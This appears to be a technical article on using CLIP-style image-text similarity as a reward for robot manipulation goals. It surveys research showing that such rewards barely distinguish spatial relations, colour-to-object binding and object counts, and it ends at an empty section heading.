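# Spatial relations, attribute binding and counting as robot manipulation goals under CLIP-style rewards

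## How a CLIP-style reward scores a manipulation goal

A CLIP-style reward scores how well a robot's camera image matches a sentence, called the goal text, that describes the finished state, such as "a red block on a blue block". One neural network turns the image into a vector, another turns the sentence into a vector, and the reward is the cosine of the angle between these two vectors, which are called embeddings. The name comes from CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), an image-text model that OpenAI published in 2021. The method is attractive because a new task needs only a new sentence, whereas older methods needed a new program to check for success. Its known weakness for manipulation is that the score depends heavily on which objects are in view, and often very little on how they are arranged, which colour belongs to which object, or how many there are.

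### Learning from a reward

In reinforcement learning a program learns by trial and error. At each moment the world is in some state *s*, which on a tabletop means the positions of the arm and of every object. The robot takes an action, the state changes, and the training software pays a reward, a single number. A policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, which is the sum of the rewards in an attempt, with later ones counting for less:

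$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots, \qquad 0 < \gamma \le 1$$

The reward is the only information about the designer's goal that training uses. If two final states earn the same reward, training does not favor the one the designer intended.

In a simulator, a programmer can compute the reward from the true object positions, such as 1 if the red block rests on the blue one and 0 otherwise. This oracle reward is useful for comparison, but each goal needs new code, and a camera above a real table does not supply the coordinates.

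### Two encoders and a contrastive loss

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet, each with its accompanying text. Each training step takes a batch of *N* pairs (they used 32,768) and computes the cosine similarity of every image with every caption, *N* × *N* numbers in all. The loss treats each image's own caption as the right answer among the *N* captions, and each caption's own image as the right answer among the *N* images. With $v_i$ for the embedding of image *i* and $u_i$ for that of its caption, both scaled to length 1, the loss is

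$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{v_i\cdot u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{v_i\cdot u_j/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{v_i\cdot u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{v_j\cdot u_i/\tau}}\right]$$

Minimizing CLIP's contrastive loss raises the similarity of the *N* matching image-caption pairs in a batch and lowers that of the *N*² − *N* mismatched ones. The learned temperature τ sets how strongly small differences in similarity affect the loss.

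Radford and colleagues chose this objective because it makes training more efficient. A network that had to predict the caption's exact words learned to recognise object classes three times more slowly than one that predicted only which words occurred, in any order. Replacing that prediction with the contrastive objective made learning another four times faster. However, the contrastive objective probably also makes the encoder less sensitive to word order. The correct caption has to score higher only than the other captions in its batch, which come from unrelated web pages. A batch will hardly ever contain both "a red block on a blue block" and "a blue block on a red block", so an encoder that registers only red, blue and block gets nearly every comparison right. An encoder could also learn the order, but this would reduce the loss very little.

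### The reward and its variants

Write *f* for the image encoder, *g* for the text encoder, *x(s)* for the camera image of state *s*, and *l* for the goal text. The raw CLIP-style reward is

$$r(s) = \cos\big(f(x(s)),\, g(l)\big) = \frac{f(x(s))\cdot g(l)}{\lVert f(x(s))\rVert\,\lVert g(l)\rVert}$$

Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used this quantity as the reward to train a simulated humanoid. They embedded the sentence once, embedded the stored camera frames in batches, and passed the cosines to a standard learning algorithm. Five of eight poses, including kneeling and the splits, reached a success rate of 100%. "Arms crossed" stayed at 0% and "hands on hips" at 64%. Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that both poses look too similar to ordinary standing for CLIP to distinguish them from it.

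They also tried a version with a second, neutral sentence such as "a humanoid robot". Let **s**, **g** and **b** be the unit embeddings of the image, the goal text and the neutral text, and let *L* be the line through **b** and **g**. The reward becomes

$$r(s) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \alpha\,\mathrm{proj}_L\,\mathbf{s} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{s} - \mathbf{g}\rVert^2$$

When α = 0, this equals the raw score. A larger α removes more of the image content unrelated to the change from neutral to goal.

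Cui, Niekum and colleagues (2022), in *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?*, pursued a similar aim with a framework they named ZeST. Besides the raw score they used difference features, which compare the change since the first frame with the change that the user describes:

$$r(s_t) = \mathrm{sim}\big(f(x(s_t)) - f(x(s_0)),\; g(l_{\text{goal}}) - g(l_{\text{start}})\big)$$

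Here "sim" is the cosine or a score based on Euclidean distance, and the two texts might be "an open microwave" and "a closed microwave". A user can also supply images instead of texts, and these worked far better in Cui and colleagues' simulated kitchen. They ranked stored frames by similarity to the goal and checked how many of the top 25 showed the task done. Averaged over six tasks, CLIP reached 90.8% with goal images from the same scene but only 9.8% with text, which is below the 11.4% expected from random choice. They restrict the method to tasks with a salient visual change other than a change in position, which excludes "red block on blue block".

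A graded score can also become a yes or no. Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, compared the goal text with a set of alternative texts *l′* and paid 1 only when the goal text's share of the total passed a threshold β:

$$p(s,l) = \frac{e^{f(x(s))\cdot g(l)/\tau}}{\sum_{l'} e^{f(x(s))\cdot g(l')/\tau}}, \qquad r(s) = 1 \text{ if } p(s,l) > \beta, \text{ else } 0$$

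The alternatives were drawn at random from the tasks available in the environment and kept fixed throughout training. How much a "yes" tells us depends on these alternatives. If the only alternatives to "a red block on a blue block" are "a green bowl" and "a yellow cup", any view of the two blocks will pass. The reward tests the order of the stack only if the alternatives include "a blue block on a red block". With just the two block descriptions, *p* depends on the difference *d* between their similarities to the image: $p = 1/(1+e^{-d/\tau})$. At τ = 0.01, a difference of 0.02 gives 0.88, while a difference of 0.002 gives 0.55, barely above chance.

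### Three goals and their swapped states

A spatial relation goal specifies how objects are positioned relative to one another. For example, with one red and one blue block on a table, the goal text might be "a red block on a blue block". The corresponding mistake is to put the blue block on the red one, which still gives a stack of the same two blocks in the same colours.

An attribute binding goal specifies which object has which property. A robot cannot change an object's color, so it has to choose objects that already have the right colors. Suppose red and blue blocks and red and blue bowls are within reach, the camera views an empty tray, and the goal text is "a red block and a blue bowl". The robot would get the binding wrong if it put a blue block and a red bowl on the tray.

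In a counting example, six cups are available and the goal text is "three cups in a row". The near miss is a neat row of two or four cups.

Each of these near misses is a swapped state, meaning a wrong scene that differs from the intended one only in the spatial relation, which object has which attribute, or the number of objects. A robot can easily reach such states; for example, stacking two blocks in the wrong order takes as many moves as stacking them correctly.

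### Score gap, nuisance variation and ranking

The score gap is the reward of the intended state *s\** minus the reward of the swapped state *s′*, under the same goal text:

$$\Delta = r(s^{*}) - r(s')$$

The score gap compares two images against one text. Many tests of CLIP instead compare a right and a wrong caption against one image, so their results are only indirect evidence about the score gap.

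Nuisance variation is any change in score caused by something the goal does not mention, such as arm posture, lighting or camera angle, and it can be large. Rocamonde and colleagues trained the humanoid to kneel in the simulator's original colours and got a success rate of 36%. For the same goal, more realistic textures raised the rate to 91%, and a better camera position raised it to 100%. Cui and colleagues, using goal images, found that scores for the same kind of movement shifted with viewpoint, cropping and whether the arm blocked the view, and they often had to remove the arm from the picture. *Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning* (Adeniji, Xie and colleagues, 2023) plots the scores of three vision-language methods, including ZeST, over expert demonstrations of robot tasks. The scores were noisy and did not rise smoothly as the expert neared the goal. Adeniji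 and colleagues concluded that such scores suit early exploration better than the final task.

For a learner, the absolute score matters much less than how the score ranks states. When all attempts have the same length, adding 0.5 to every reward raises every return by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. A score of 0.27 for a correct stack is therefore useful if the other states the robot can reach score lower, by a margin larger than the variation caused by factors irrelevant to the goal.

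Rocamonde and colleagues make this precise by correlating the CLIP-style reward with a true reward that is 1 in goal states and 0 elsewhere. If a fraction *p* of the states are goal states, the correlation is

$$\rho = \sqrt{p(1-p)}\;\frac{m_{\text{goal}} - m_{\text{other}}}{\sigma}$$

where the two *m* are the average scores inside and outside the goal and σ is the standard deviation of the score over all states. Any constant shift drops out. With half the states in the goal, a difference of 0.01 and a σ of 0.02, the correlation is 0.25, and halving σ doubles it.

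However, an average can hide a reward's failure to distinguish the intended stack from one with the blocks swapped. Most non-goal states in a stacking task show two blocks lying apart, and these may well score low, which keeps the correlation high even if the blue block on the red one scores the same as the intended stack.

### Embeddings as sums of concepts

Those two stacks might tie because, in the simplest model of the weakness, an embedding is the sum of one vector for each concept present, scaled to length 1. If "red block", "blue block", "on" and "beside" each get one coordinate, the goal text "a red block on a blue block" becomes (1, 1, 1, 0)/√3, and four scenes score as follows.

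| Scene in the image | Sum before scaling | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Red block on blue block (intended) | (1, 1, 1, 0) | 1.00 |
| Blue block on red block (swapped) | (1, 1, 1, 0) | 1.00 |
| The two blocks side by side | (1, 1, 0, 1) | 0.67 |
| Red block alone | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.58 |

The score rises as the robot fetches the second block and again when it stacks the two blocks, but it is the same for the right stack and the wrong one.

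Colours behave in the same way. If the coordinates now stand for red, blue, block and bowl, a red block contributes (1, 0, 1, 0) and a blue bowl (0, 1, 0, 1), which add up to (1, 1, 1, 1). A blue block contributes (0, 1, 1, 0) and a red bowl (1, 0, 0, 1), which have the same sum. Both trays score 1.00, while a red block with a red bowl scores 0.82. The tie would hold with other numbers, because a sum is the same in any order. No variant of the reward breaks the tie either, because each variant depends on the state only through *f(x(s))*, which is the same for both states.

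A wrong count changes how many times a concept appears, rather than rearranging the same concepts. If each cup adds the same vector and "in a row" adds a perpendicular one, three cups in a row give (3, 1), two give (2, 1) and four give (4, 1). If the goal text is also (3, 1), the row of three scores 1, the row of two 0.990 and the row of four 0.997. The intended row scores highest, but only by a small margin. The margin would be wider if the image encoder had a separate component for "three".

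*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) describes this kind of scoring as bag-of-words behaviour, in which the model treats an image or a text as an unordered set of concepts.

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that a space of this kind has to work by addition. Suppose the embedding of an image with two objects should lie as close as possible to the embeddings of each object alone and as far as possible from those of all other objects. If the single-object embeddings spread evenly around the sphere, the best position is the scaled sum of the two. Kang and colleagues then model a colour as a small shift of the object's vector towards the embedding of the colour word. For objects that the colours suit equally well, such as a car and a ball, the two pairings land on the same point:

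$$i(x_a, y_b) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1-\delta)(i(x)+i(y)) + p\,t(a) + q\,t(b)\big] = i(x_b, y_a)$$

Here *i* and *t* are image and text embeddings, *x* and *y* the objects, *a* and *b* the colours, and δ, *p* and *q* fixed weights. Kang and colleagues conclude that no space of the CLIP type can represent both the contents of a scene and the binding of its attributes. Their premises don't support a conclusion this strong, because their condition for representing contents requires only that the image lie closer to the words for objects it shows than to the words for objects it lacks. An embedding could move slightly off the exact sum, in a direction that encodes which colour belongs to which object, and still meet that condition. They report that their result holds under random noise in the colour shift, but this does not rule out a systematic displacement.

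CLIP's embeddings are roughly additive in practice. In *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023) averaged CLIP's embeddings of captions such as "an image of a [attribute] [object]" to get one vector per attribute and one per object. On MIT-States, a photo collection with attribute-object labels, they replaced 28,175 caption embeddings with sums of these 360 vectors. The sums identified the right pair for 11.5% of images, against 7.7% with the full captions. On a second collection, UT Zappos, the sums did slightly worse than the captions, at 10.8% against 12.4%. *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning* (2024) reports a similar result on CLEVR, a set of rendered scenes with simple coloured shapes. A linear model given only CLIP's scores for "red" and "sphere" can predict whether a scene contains a red sphere, with a mean average precision of up to 0.971 for such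 composites. This additivity is not enough to make swapped pairings tie. Trager and colleagues' captions named only one object each, so no attribute could be assigned to the wrong object. A tie also requires that "red" add the same vector whichever object in the scene it describes.

That assumption is false if taken literally. Koishigarina and colleagues trained linear classifiers on frozen CLIP embeddings to name the attribute of a given object in a two-object scene. On pairings absent from the training data, accuracy was 95 to 99% for images and 99 to 100% for texts. Image accuracy was only 66% with comparison encoders they trained to register attributes without linking them to objects. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) reports that subtracting the concept components from CLIP's image embeddings cut the accuracy of reading off single concepts from 0.94 to 0.05, while accuracy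 for whole objects, with their concepts correctly combined, fell only from 0.96 to 0.85.

Even so, the same encoders come close to guessing when they have to match an image with the right one of two colour-swapped captions. The two findings are compatible. Let *m* be the midpoint between the image embeddings of the intended and the swapped state, so that the embeddings are *m* + *w* and *m* − *w*. The score gap is then

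$$\Delta = 2\,w\cdot g(l)$$

with all embeddings at length 1. The vector *w* can be long enough for a classifier to find and still lie almost at right angles to the goal text, in which case the reward barely registers it. The text encoder can also spoil the reward by itself. If it gives "a red block on a blue block" and "a blue block on a red block" the same embedding, the score gaps for the two goals are equal and opposite, and a reward that favours the right stack for one sentence favours the wrong stack for the other. The sum model sets *w* to zero. For an actual encoder, the size of *w* · *g(l)* is something to measure, on images of both states.

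## Spatial relations: which block is on which

A spatial relation is an ordered claim about two or more objects. "A red block on a blue block" has the form on(red, blue), and swapping the arguments gives on(blue, red), which describes a different stack. Swapping makes no difference for some relations, such as "beside", but it reverses "left of", because "blue left of red" means the same as "red right of blue". A reward for an ordered relation must depend on which object fills which role.

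A robot that should build on(red, blue) can go wrong in three ways. It can put the blue block on the red one. It can produce the wrong relation, for example by leaving the blocks side by side. Or it can place the red block behind the blue one, so that the red block only appears to sit on top in the camera image. The additive model of the previous section does not cover this third error, because the image is already misleading before any encoder processes it.

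### Whose left, and how far away

The meaning of "left" depends on the frame of reference. In the viewer's frame, it means towards the left side of the image. An object with a front, such as a chair, also has its own left. If a robot faces the camera across the table, its left is the image's right. Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, used the viewer's left in their tests and noted that captions scraped from the web follow no single convention. This ambiguity lowers accuracy even when a method locates both objects correctly. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Readout Blindness*, traced some errors of a position-based method to photographs whose annotators had used the object's frame instead of the viewer's.

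"In front of" is harder still. It can mean nearer to the camera than another object, or on the side that the other object faces. A single camera doesn't record distance, so a small cup close by and a large cup farther away can have the same outline in the image. Overlap, apparent size and height in the image give hints, but converting these into distances requires assumptions about object sizes or the table's position.

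Even "on" depends on depth. Suppose the camera is 50 cm above the table, the blocks are 5 cm tall and the blue block is 90 cm away. The line of sight to the bottom edge of a red block on top of the blue one, if extended, reaches the table at 100 cm. For camera height *H*, block height *h* and distance *z*, that point lies at

$$z' = \frac{zH}{H-h}$$

From a camera angled down at the table, a red block a certain distance behind a blue one fills almost the same part of the image as a red block stacked on it, and looks about a tenth smaller. The top of the blue block is visible in the first scene and covered in the second, but this is a small detail in an image that the encoder reduces to a single vector. A camera at table height would distinguish the scenes because the blue block would hide a red block behind it. A camera directly overhead would work poorly because the upper block of a stack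 hides the lower one.

### One sentence and two images

In *ReCLIP*, Subramanian, Merrill and colleagues (2022) ran an early test of spatial relations in isolation. They were building a system that finds the object a phrase describes, and needed to know whether CLIP could handle phrases such as "the cat to the left of the dog". They tested six CLIP models of different sizes and designs on scenes of spheres, cubes and cylinders in eight colours, rendered with the generator behind CLEVR.

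The test has two versions. In the text-pair version, CLIP scores one image against two sentences, such as "a blue sphere to the left of a red cylinder" and the same sentence with "right" instead of "left". The relations are left, right, in front and behind. In the image-pair version, CLIP scores one sentence against two images, only one of which fits. Each version has a control without relations. In the text-pair control, the correct sentence lists the objects in the scene, and the wrong one replaces one of them with an absent object. In the image-pair control, CLIP has to match a list of objects to the one image that contains them.

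| Version | Items | Spatial accuracy, six models | Object control, six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One image, two sentences | 295 | 43.4–52.9% | 89.8–96.3% |
| One sentence, two images | 227 | 48.9–51.5% | 94.3–97.4% |

Guessing would give 50%. With 227 items, the sampling error is about 6.5 percentage points either way, so all six spatial results in the image-pair version are compatible with guessing. None of the models is likely to have a true accuracy much above 58%. The control rules out the explanation that the rendered shapes were too unfamiliar for CLIP.

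Only the image-pair version resembles a reward, because an item counts as correct exactly when the score gap Δ is positive. In the text-pair version, a general bias toward one sentence can decide the result. *Discarded or Unreachable?* (Mostajabdaveh and Zhou, 2026) reports extreme cases in which a model choosing between captions was right on 99% of the photographs of one relation and 7% of those of the opposite relation, because it picked the same caption nearly every time. With one sentence and two images, this bias adds the same amount to both scores and cancels. A bias toward one image regardless of the sentence does not cancel, but it also affects a robot's reward.

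Subramanian and colleagues also tested ALBEF, which has an additional network that processes image and text together. It scored 53.7% on the spatial image pairs and 90.8% on the control, so joint processing alone did not enable the model to tell spatial relations apart reliably.

Their remedy was to use CLIP only for recognising objects and to handle the relations by rule. A detector proposes boxes, a parser splits the phrase into object descriptions and relation words, and CLIP estimates for each box how well a cropped or blurred view of it fits each description. For "A left of B", with $\pi_A(i)$ the probability that box *i* shows A, the system computes

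$$\pi'_A(i) \propto \pi_A(i)\sum_j r(i,j)\,\pi_B(j)$$

where *r(i, j)* is 1 if the centre of box *i* lies to the left of the centre of box *j*, and 0 otherwise. Similar rules cover right, above, below, bigger and smaller, and "inside" is the share of one box's area that overlaps the other. On the validation set of RefCOCO, a collection of photographs with descriptive phrases, the rules raised accuracy from 42.0% to 45.8%. They operate on the flat image, however, and treat "behind" as "higher up in the picture", which led to errors with phrases such as "person behind the fence". Robots that learn from demonstrations can have the same difficulty with relations: Luo, Li and Wu (2023), in *Grounding Object Relations in Language-Conditioned Robotic Manipulation with Semantic-Spatial Reasoning*, report that CLIPort, a manipulation system built on CLIP's encoders, never succeeded when the instruction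 located objects by left, right, front and back.

### Photographs of a mug on, under and beside a table

Rendered shapes are unlike the photographs CLIP was trained on, so Kamath and colleagues took 820 photographs of household objects, in 205 sets of four, and published them as the What'sUp benchmark. Half of the photographs show an object on, under, left of or right of a table or chair. The other half show two objects of similar size on a black tabletop, with one in front of, behind, left of or right of the other. A tripod kept the view constant, so little except the placement changes within a set. The model had to choose among four captions that differed only in the preposition.

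People got all 100 sampled items right, and guessing gives 25%. The smaller of two CLIP models scored 31.0% and the larger 26.1%. NegCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on captions with shuffled words, scored 34.4%. None of the 18 models in the study scored above 48%.

Kamath and colleagues looked for causes in LAION-2B, a public set of captioned web images that other groups have used to train CLIP-style models. Only 0.2% of the captions contained a spatial preposition, and many of those were ambiguous or easy to guess without the picture, like "a house above water". They also suspected that training batches lacked copies of captions with the preposition reversed. To test this, they fine-tuned CLIP on four million LAION captions with prepositions, plus a reversed copy of each. The loss stayed at about 5.0, compared with 0.01 without the reversed copies. CLIP divided its probability about equally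 between the true caption and its reversal.

For photographs of one object behind another, two CLIP-style models trained on LAION chose correctly between "A behind B" and "B behind A" 52% of the time. Accuracy rose to 67% when the captions read "B with A in the background" and the reverse. The word "background" occurs in 0.84% of LAION captions, about four times as often as all the tested prepositions combined. The captions in each pair differ only in which object is behind the other, so the result shows that a contrastive score can capture the order of two objects when the training captions describe it often enough. Kamath and colleagues found no other word with this effect.

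### Newer encoders

Encoders have improved much since the original CLIP, through better-filtered training data (DataComp, DFN and MetaCLIP) and new training recipes (SigLIP 2, a 2025 family from Google). Mostajabdaveh and Zhou tested ten encoders, including all of these. In the test closest to a reward, they compared two What'sUp photographs of the same objects under one caption. Average accuracy was 50.2% for left against right, and the encoders ranged from 50.5% to 72.8% for "on" against "under".

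They then built a larger test from COCO, a standard collection of 118,287 annotated photographs. Each query names two objects and a relation. They compare the score of a photograph that fits the query with the scores of up to 20 others that contain the same kinds of objects in the reverse arrangement. The figures below give the share of these others that scored lower than the fitting photograph.

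| Encoder | Left/right | Above/below |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-B/16) | 51.0% | 49.7% |
| DataComp | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| DFN | 51.2% | 52.6% |
| MetaCLIP | 51.3% | 50.6% |
| SigLIP 2, base | 52.2% | 51.2% |
| SigLIP 2, large | 52.5% | 51.2% |
| SigLIP 2, So400m | 52.7% | 52.4% |

Some of these figures are reliably above 50%, but by so little that Mostajabdaveh and Zhou attribute the excess to how people tend to compose photographs. Left/right accuracy rises by half a percentage point from the smallest SigLIP 2 model to the largest.

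Li and colleagues reached the same result with one image and two captions. On 3,918 left/right items from the VG-Relation benchmark, five encoders including SigLIP 2, DFN and MetaCLIP scored between 49.1% and 50.5%. Three models that other groups had fine-tuned for word order and composition scored between 48.8% and 51.3%.

So neither scale nor cleaner data has closed the gap for contrastive scores. The photographs are no longer difficult for AI in general, though. Li and colleagues also gave the What'sUp questions to Qwen3.6-27B, a language model that takes images and answers in words, and it got 99.4% right on one half of the benchmark and 100% on the other.

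Training on captions that state spatial relations did not improve the contrastive score's left/right accuracy. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou trained 24 CLIP models from scratch on 373,528 annotated photographs and varied the share of captions that stated a true relation, up to all of them. Left/right accuracy on What'sUp stayed at 50.0% on average, whatever the share. Even with a relation in every caption, the text embeddings for "left" and "right" had a cosine similarity of 0.987. When they put the exact left/right counterpart of each example into the same batch, accuracy was between 47.1% and 52.9%.

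There is some evidence that models can learn direction from a contrastive objective. Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa (2026), in *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models*, trained small encoders with a CLIP-style objective on artificial one-dimensional scenes. The encoders learned left and right and applied the relation to object pairs absent from training. The variety of object labels mattered more for this generalization than the variety of layouts. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou also cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on synthetic pictures and their left/right swaps raised accuracy on VG-Relation from 49% to 56–57%. Reliable learning of direction on photographs of many kinds of objects has yet to be demonstrated.

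### Where the direction gets lost

In the previous section's formula for the score gap, Δ = 2*w* · *g(l)*, the vector *w* is half the difference between the two image embeddings. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou measured *w* for mirror images, which exchange left and right and leave nearly everything else alone. If *z(I)* is the embedding of a photograph and *z(FI)* that of its mirror image, then

$$w = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(I) - z(FI)\big)$$

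On the What'sUp photographs, a linear classifier given only *w* distinguished left from right with 77 to 99% accuracy, depending on the encoder. These image embeddings therefore encode the relation, but matching them to captions does not recover it. The direction between the text embeddings for "left" and "right" was nearly perpendicular to the direction that separates the images, with an absolute cosine of at most 0.079.

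They also checked that this geometry is enough to account for the failure. Let *d* be the difference between the average scores of "left" and "right" photographs, and *s* the standard deviation of the scores within each group. If the scores in each group are roughly normally distributed, the expected accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2s}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula predicted the measured left/right accuracies to within 1.6 percentage points on average. With the best possible scoring direction in place of the captions, it gives 93.5% on the same embeddings, from which actual captions extract 50.2%.

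To find better wording, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou searched a million captions for each encoder, chose the pair that did best on half of the objects and tested it on the other half. Nine of the ten encoders scored between 49% and 56%. The tenth, a convolutional model named ConvNeXt-CLIP, reached 68% with a pair in which one caption begins "somewhat a picture of the the blanket lies on the left-hand side". A designer would need labelled images to find such a goal text, and could use them to train a classifier instead.

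Another of their experiments is more relevant to stacked blocks. They pasted two cut-out objects onto a plain background and rotated the arrangement in steps of 90 degrees, so that object A appeared to the right of B, then below, to the left and above. Opposite arrangements, like a correct stack and a reversed one, use the same two positions and differ only in which object occupies which. A classifier using the image embedding could tell horizontal arrangements from vertical ones almost perfectly (99.8 to 100%). It could hardly tell which object was at which end, with an accuracy of 46% to 59% for left against right, and more flexible classifiers did little better. The order is missing or nearly missing from the embedding of these images, so no choice of goal text could recover it.

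The image-text score did poorly even on the axis, which the embedding retains. It identified the arrangement in 25 to 31% of cases, whereas a score that recognised the axis and guessed the order would reach 50%. A reward based on this score could therefore confuse a stack with the reversed stack or with two blocks side by side. The score might distinguish "on" from "beside" better on a real tabletop, because pasted cut-outs lack the contact and shadows of a real stack.

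The order is lost late in the image encoder. The encoder first computes a feature for each patch of the image, then pools these features into a single vector. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou recovered the arrangement of the same pasted objects from the patch features in 81 to 99% of cases by comparing where each object's name matched best. *Sophon* (2026) likewise reports that simple classifiers on the middle layers of SigLIP's image encoder identify directions with about 85% accuracy, the same as for CLIP.

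The text encoder loses information as well. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) compared CLIP's representations with a bag of the caption's words. CLIP kept 81 to 102% of the bag of words' signal about colour, but only 16 to 22% of its signal about spatial relations. Cutting each caption down to the one relevant sentence raised the spatial figure to 52%, which is a reason to keep goal texts short.

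### Relations with a typical look

Some relations, however, have a typical look. Many photographs show fruit in a bowl, with the rim overlapping the fruit, and CLIP could learn to associate this visual pattern with the words "in a bowl". It would then score the relation correctly without representing which object is in which. That would be good enough for a reward, provided that the wrong scenes the robot could produce look different.

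The results for "on" and "under" partly support the objection. The best encoder reached 72.8% on this pair in the What'sUp photographs, while left/right stayed at chance. A mug on a table and a mug under it differ in more than relative position, since the table top hides different things and the mug has a different background. In the COCO test, where the competing photographs show the same kinds of objects in reverse order, vertical accuracy was again close to 50%.

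High accuracy on vertical relations can also come from the caption alone. Li and colleagues controlled for this by replacing each photograph with an unrelated one and scoring the same captions again. On the vertical relations of VG-Relation, NegCLIP chose the right caption 80.1% of the time with the right photograph and 69.9% with an unrelated one, so most of its accuracy came from a preference for plausible sentences. SigLIP 2 scored 43.1% with the right photograph, which is worse than guessing, but only 27.1% with an unrelated one. The right photograph added 10 points for NegCLIP, 16 for SigLIP 2 and 8.5 for CLIP. On left/right relations, it added less than one point for each model. The score does respond to vertical relations in the image, but much more weakly than NegCLIP's raw accuracy suggests.

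Mostajabdaveh and Zhou compared What'sUp photographs with upside-down copies. CLIP preferred the upright version 68.9% of the time with the correct caption and 66.0% of the time with the opposite caption, so nearly all of the effect was a preference for ordinary-looking pictures. In a reward, this preference helps when the goal is the usual arrangement but hinders the robot when the goal is unusual, such as a mug under a table.

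This does not help with two blocks of the same size, because neither stacking order is more usual. "A block in a bowl" is a better candidate, because the bowl does not fit into the block and the most likely error, a block beside the bowl, looks different from most angles. However, none of these tests includes "in", so the argument for containment relies on an analogy with "on" and "under". It also depends on the camera position, because from a low angle a block behind the bowl can show above the rim much as a block inside it does.

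## Attribute binding: which object has which colour

Attribute binding assigns each property in a scene to the object that has it. In the first section's example, a list of the concepts in the image (red, blue, block, bowl) fits both the tray with a red block and a blue bowl and the tray with the colours swapped. The two trays differ only in which object has which colour. Binding does not depend on position, because "a red block and a blue bowl" is true wherever the objects lie.

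*How can embedding models bind concepts?* turns this into two conditions on a score. Concept recognition requires every colour and shape in the image to score higher than any colour or shape that is absent. Object recognition requires the same of whole objects. Let *O(s)* be the set of objects in scene *s*, and *r(s, o)* the similarity between the image of *s* and a text naming object *o*, such as "red block". The second condition is then

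$$\min_{o\in O(s)} r(s,o) \;>\; \max_{o'\notin O(s)} r(s,o')$$

A score binds if it meets both conditions. The additive model from the first section meets only the first condition. With a red block and a blue bowl in view, it scores "blue block" as high as "red block", because the scene contains both something blue and a block.

### Misread colours, wrong choices and swapped pairings

In a pure binding error, the encoder represents every colour and shape correctly but not which colour belongs to which shape. A robot can also end up with an object of the wrong colour for other reasons. The encoder may misclassify a colour, such as brown as grey, which can happen even with a single object in view. Or the score may be correct while the policy still acts on the wrong object, perhaps because it learned to reach for the nearest block.

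For the goal text "a red block and a blue bowl", four wrong trays show the difference.

| Objects on the tray | Missing from the goal's concepts | Likely error if the tray scores as high as the right one |
|---|---|---|
| Red block only | blue, bowl | Missed object |
| Red block, red bowl | blue | Missed colour |
| Brown block, blue bowl | red | Misread colour |
| Blue block, red bowl | nothing | Lost pairing |

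Only the last tray isolates binding, because an encoder can reject the other three by checking which concepts are present. A test of binding therefore needs both colours and both kinds of object in the image. The objects must differ in kind because, if a red die and a blue die exchange colours, the caption "a red die and a blue die" is still true.

### The ARO benchmark

Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) built a large test of this kind in *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave Like Bags-of-Words*. Their benchmark, ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order), has more than 50,000 items and includes the VG-Relation set from the previous section. The attribution part has 28,748 items drawn from Visual Genome, a collection of annotated photographs. Each item is a photograph cropped to the smallest box that contains two annotated objects, with one correct caption and one with the attributes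 swapped. For a photograph of a crouched cat and an open door, for example, the wrong caption is "the open cat and the crouched door".

On the attribution test, where guessing gives 50%, CLIP scored 62%, Flava 73%, X-VLM 87% and BLIP 88%. BLIP's result does not carry over to a CLIP-style reward. Kang and colleagues, who compared models with a joint embedding space, report only 59.4% for BLIP on the same test. The scores probably differ because BLIP can also score a pair with a network that processes image and text together, which does better than the cosine between two separate embeddings.

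Even CLIP's 62% may overstate its ability to bind. Swapping attributes can produce an implausible caption, such as one describing an "open" cat, so a text encoder that scores sensible sentences higher will often pick the right caption without help from the image. Rendered scenes avoid this problem because any colour is plausible for any shape. When Koishigarina and colleagues tested CLIP on such scenes with a correct caption and a colour-swapped one, it chose the correct one 50 to 58% of the time, depending on the set of images.

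Models can score below chance when captions name only one object. On CLEVR-bind, a test with rendered shapes, guessing gives 25%, but Kang and colleagues report 20 to 22% for two CLIP models, 13.3% for SigLIP and 11.1% for BLIP. Koishigarina and colleagues consider this kind of test unfair because the wrong caption can cover more of the picture than the right one. If the image shows a yellow sphere and a red cube, "yellow cube" takes one concept from each object, while "yellow sphere" describes only the sphere. This effect would matter for a reward, because the goal text "a red block" could give a higher reward for a tray with a blue block and a red bowl than for a tray with a red block and a blue bowl.

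In the order part of ARO, a model must pick a photograph's original caption from five options, four of which are reshuffled copies, so guessing gives 20%. BLIP scored close to that and Flava scored below it. CLIP did better, with 48% on captions from COCO and 60% on those from Flickr30k, another photograph collection, according to Koishigarina and colleagues. An encoder that ignored word order would score 20%, so CLIP's text encoder is not literally a bag of words. However, a model could pick the original caption by recognising a well-formed sentence, without using the image.

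Yuksekgonul and colleagues also looked for the cause. They examined retrieval, the task usually used to evaluate CLIP-style models, in which a model must find an image's caption among thousands of others. They shuffled the words of every caption in two standard retrieval tests, with 5,000 and 1,000 images. In a second experiment they cut each image into strips or nine patches and shuffled those. Most models lost little accuracy either way, so retrieval on these collections hardly requires information about word order or image layout. Because contrastive training is itself retrieval within a batch, they hypothesise that it gives models little incentive to learn which attribute goes with which object. The shuffling shows that a model can do well at retrieval without this knowledge, but not that training fails to provide it.

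### Binding inside each encoder

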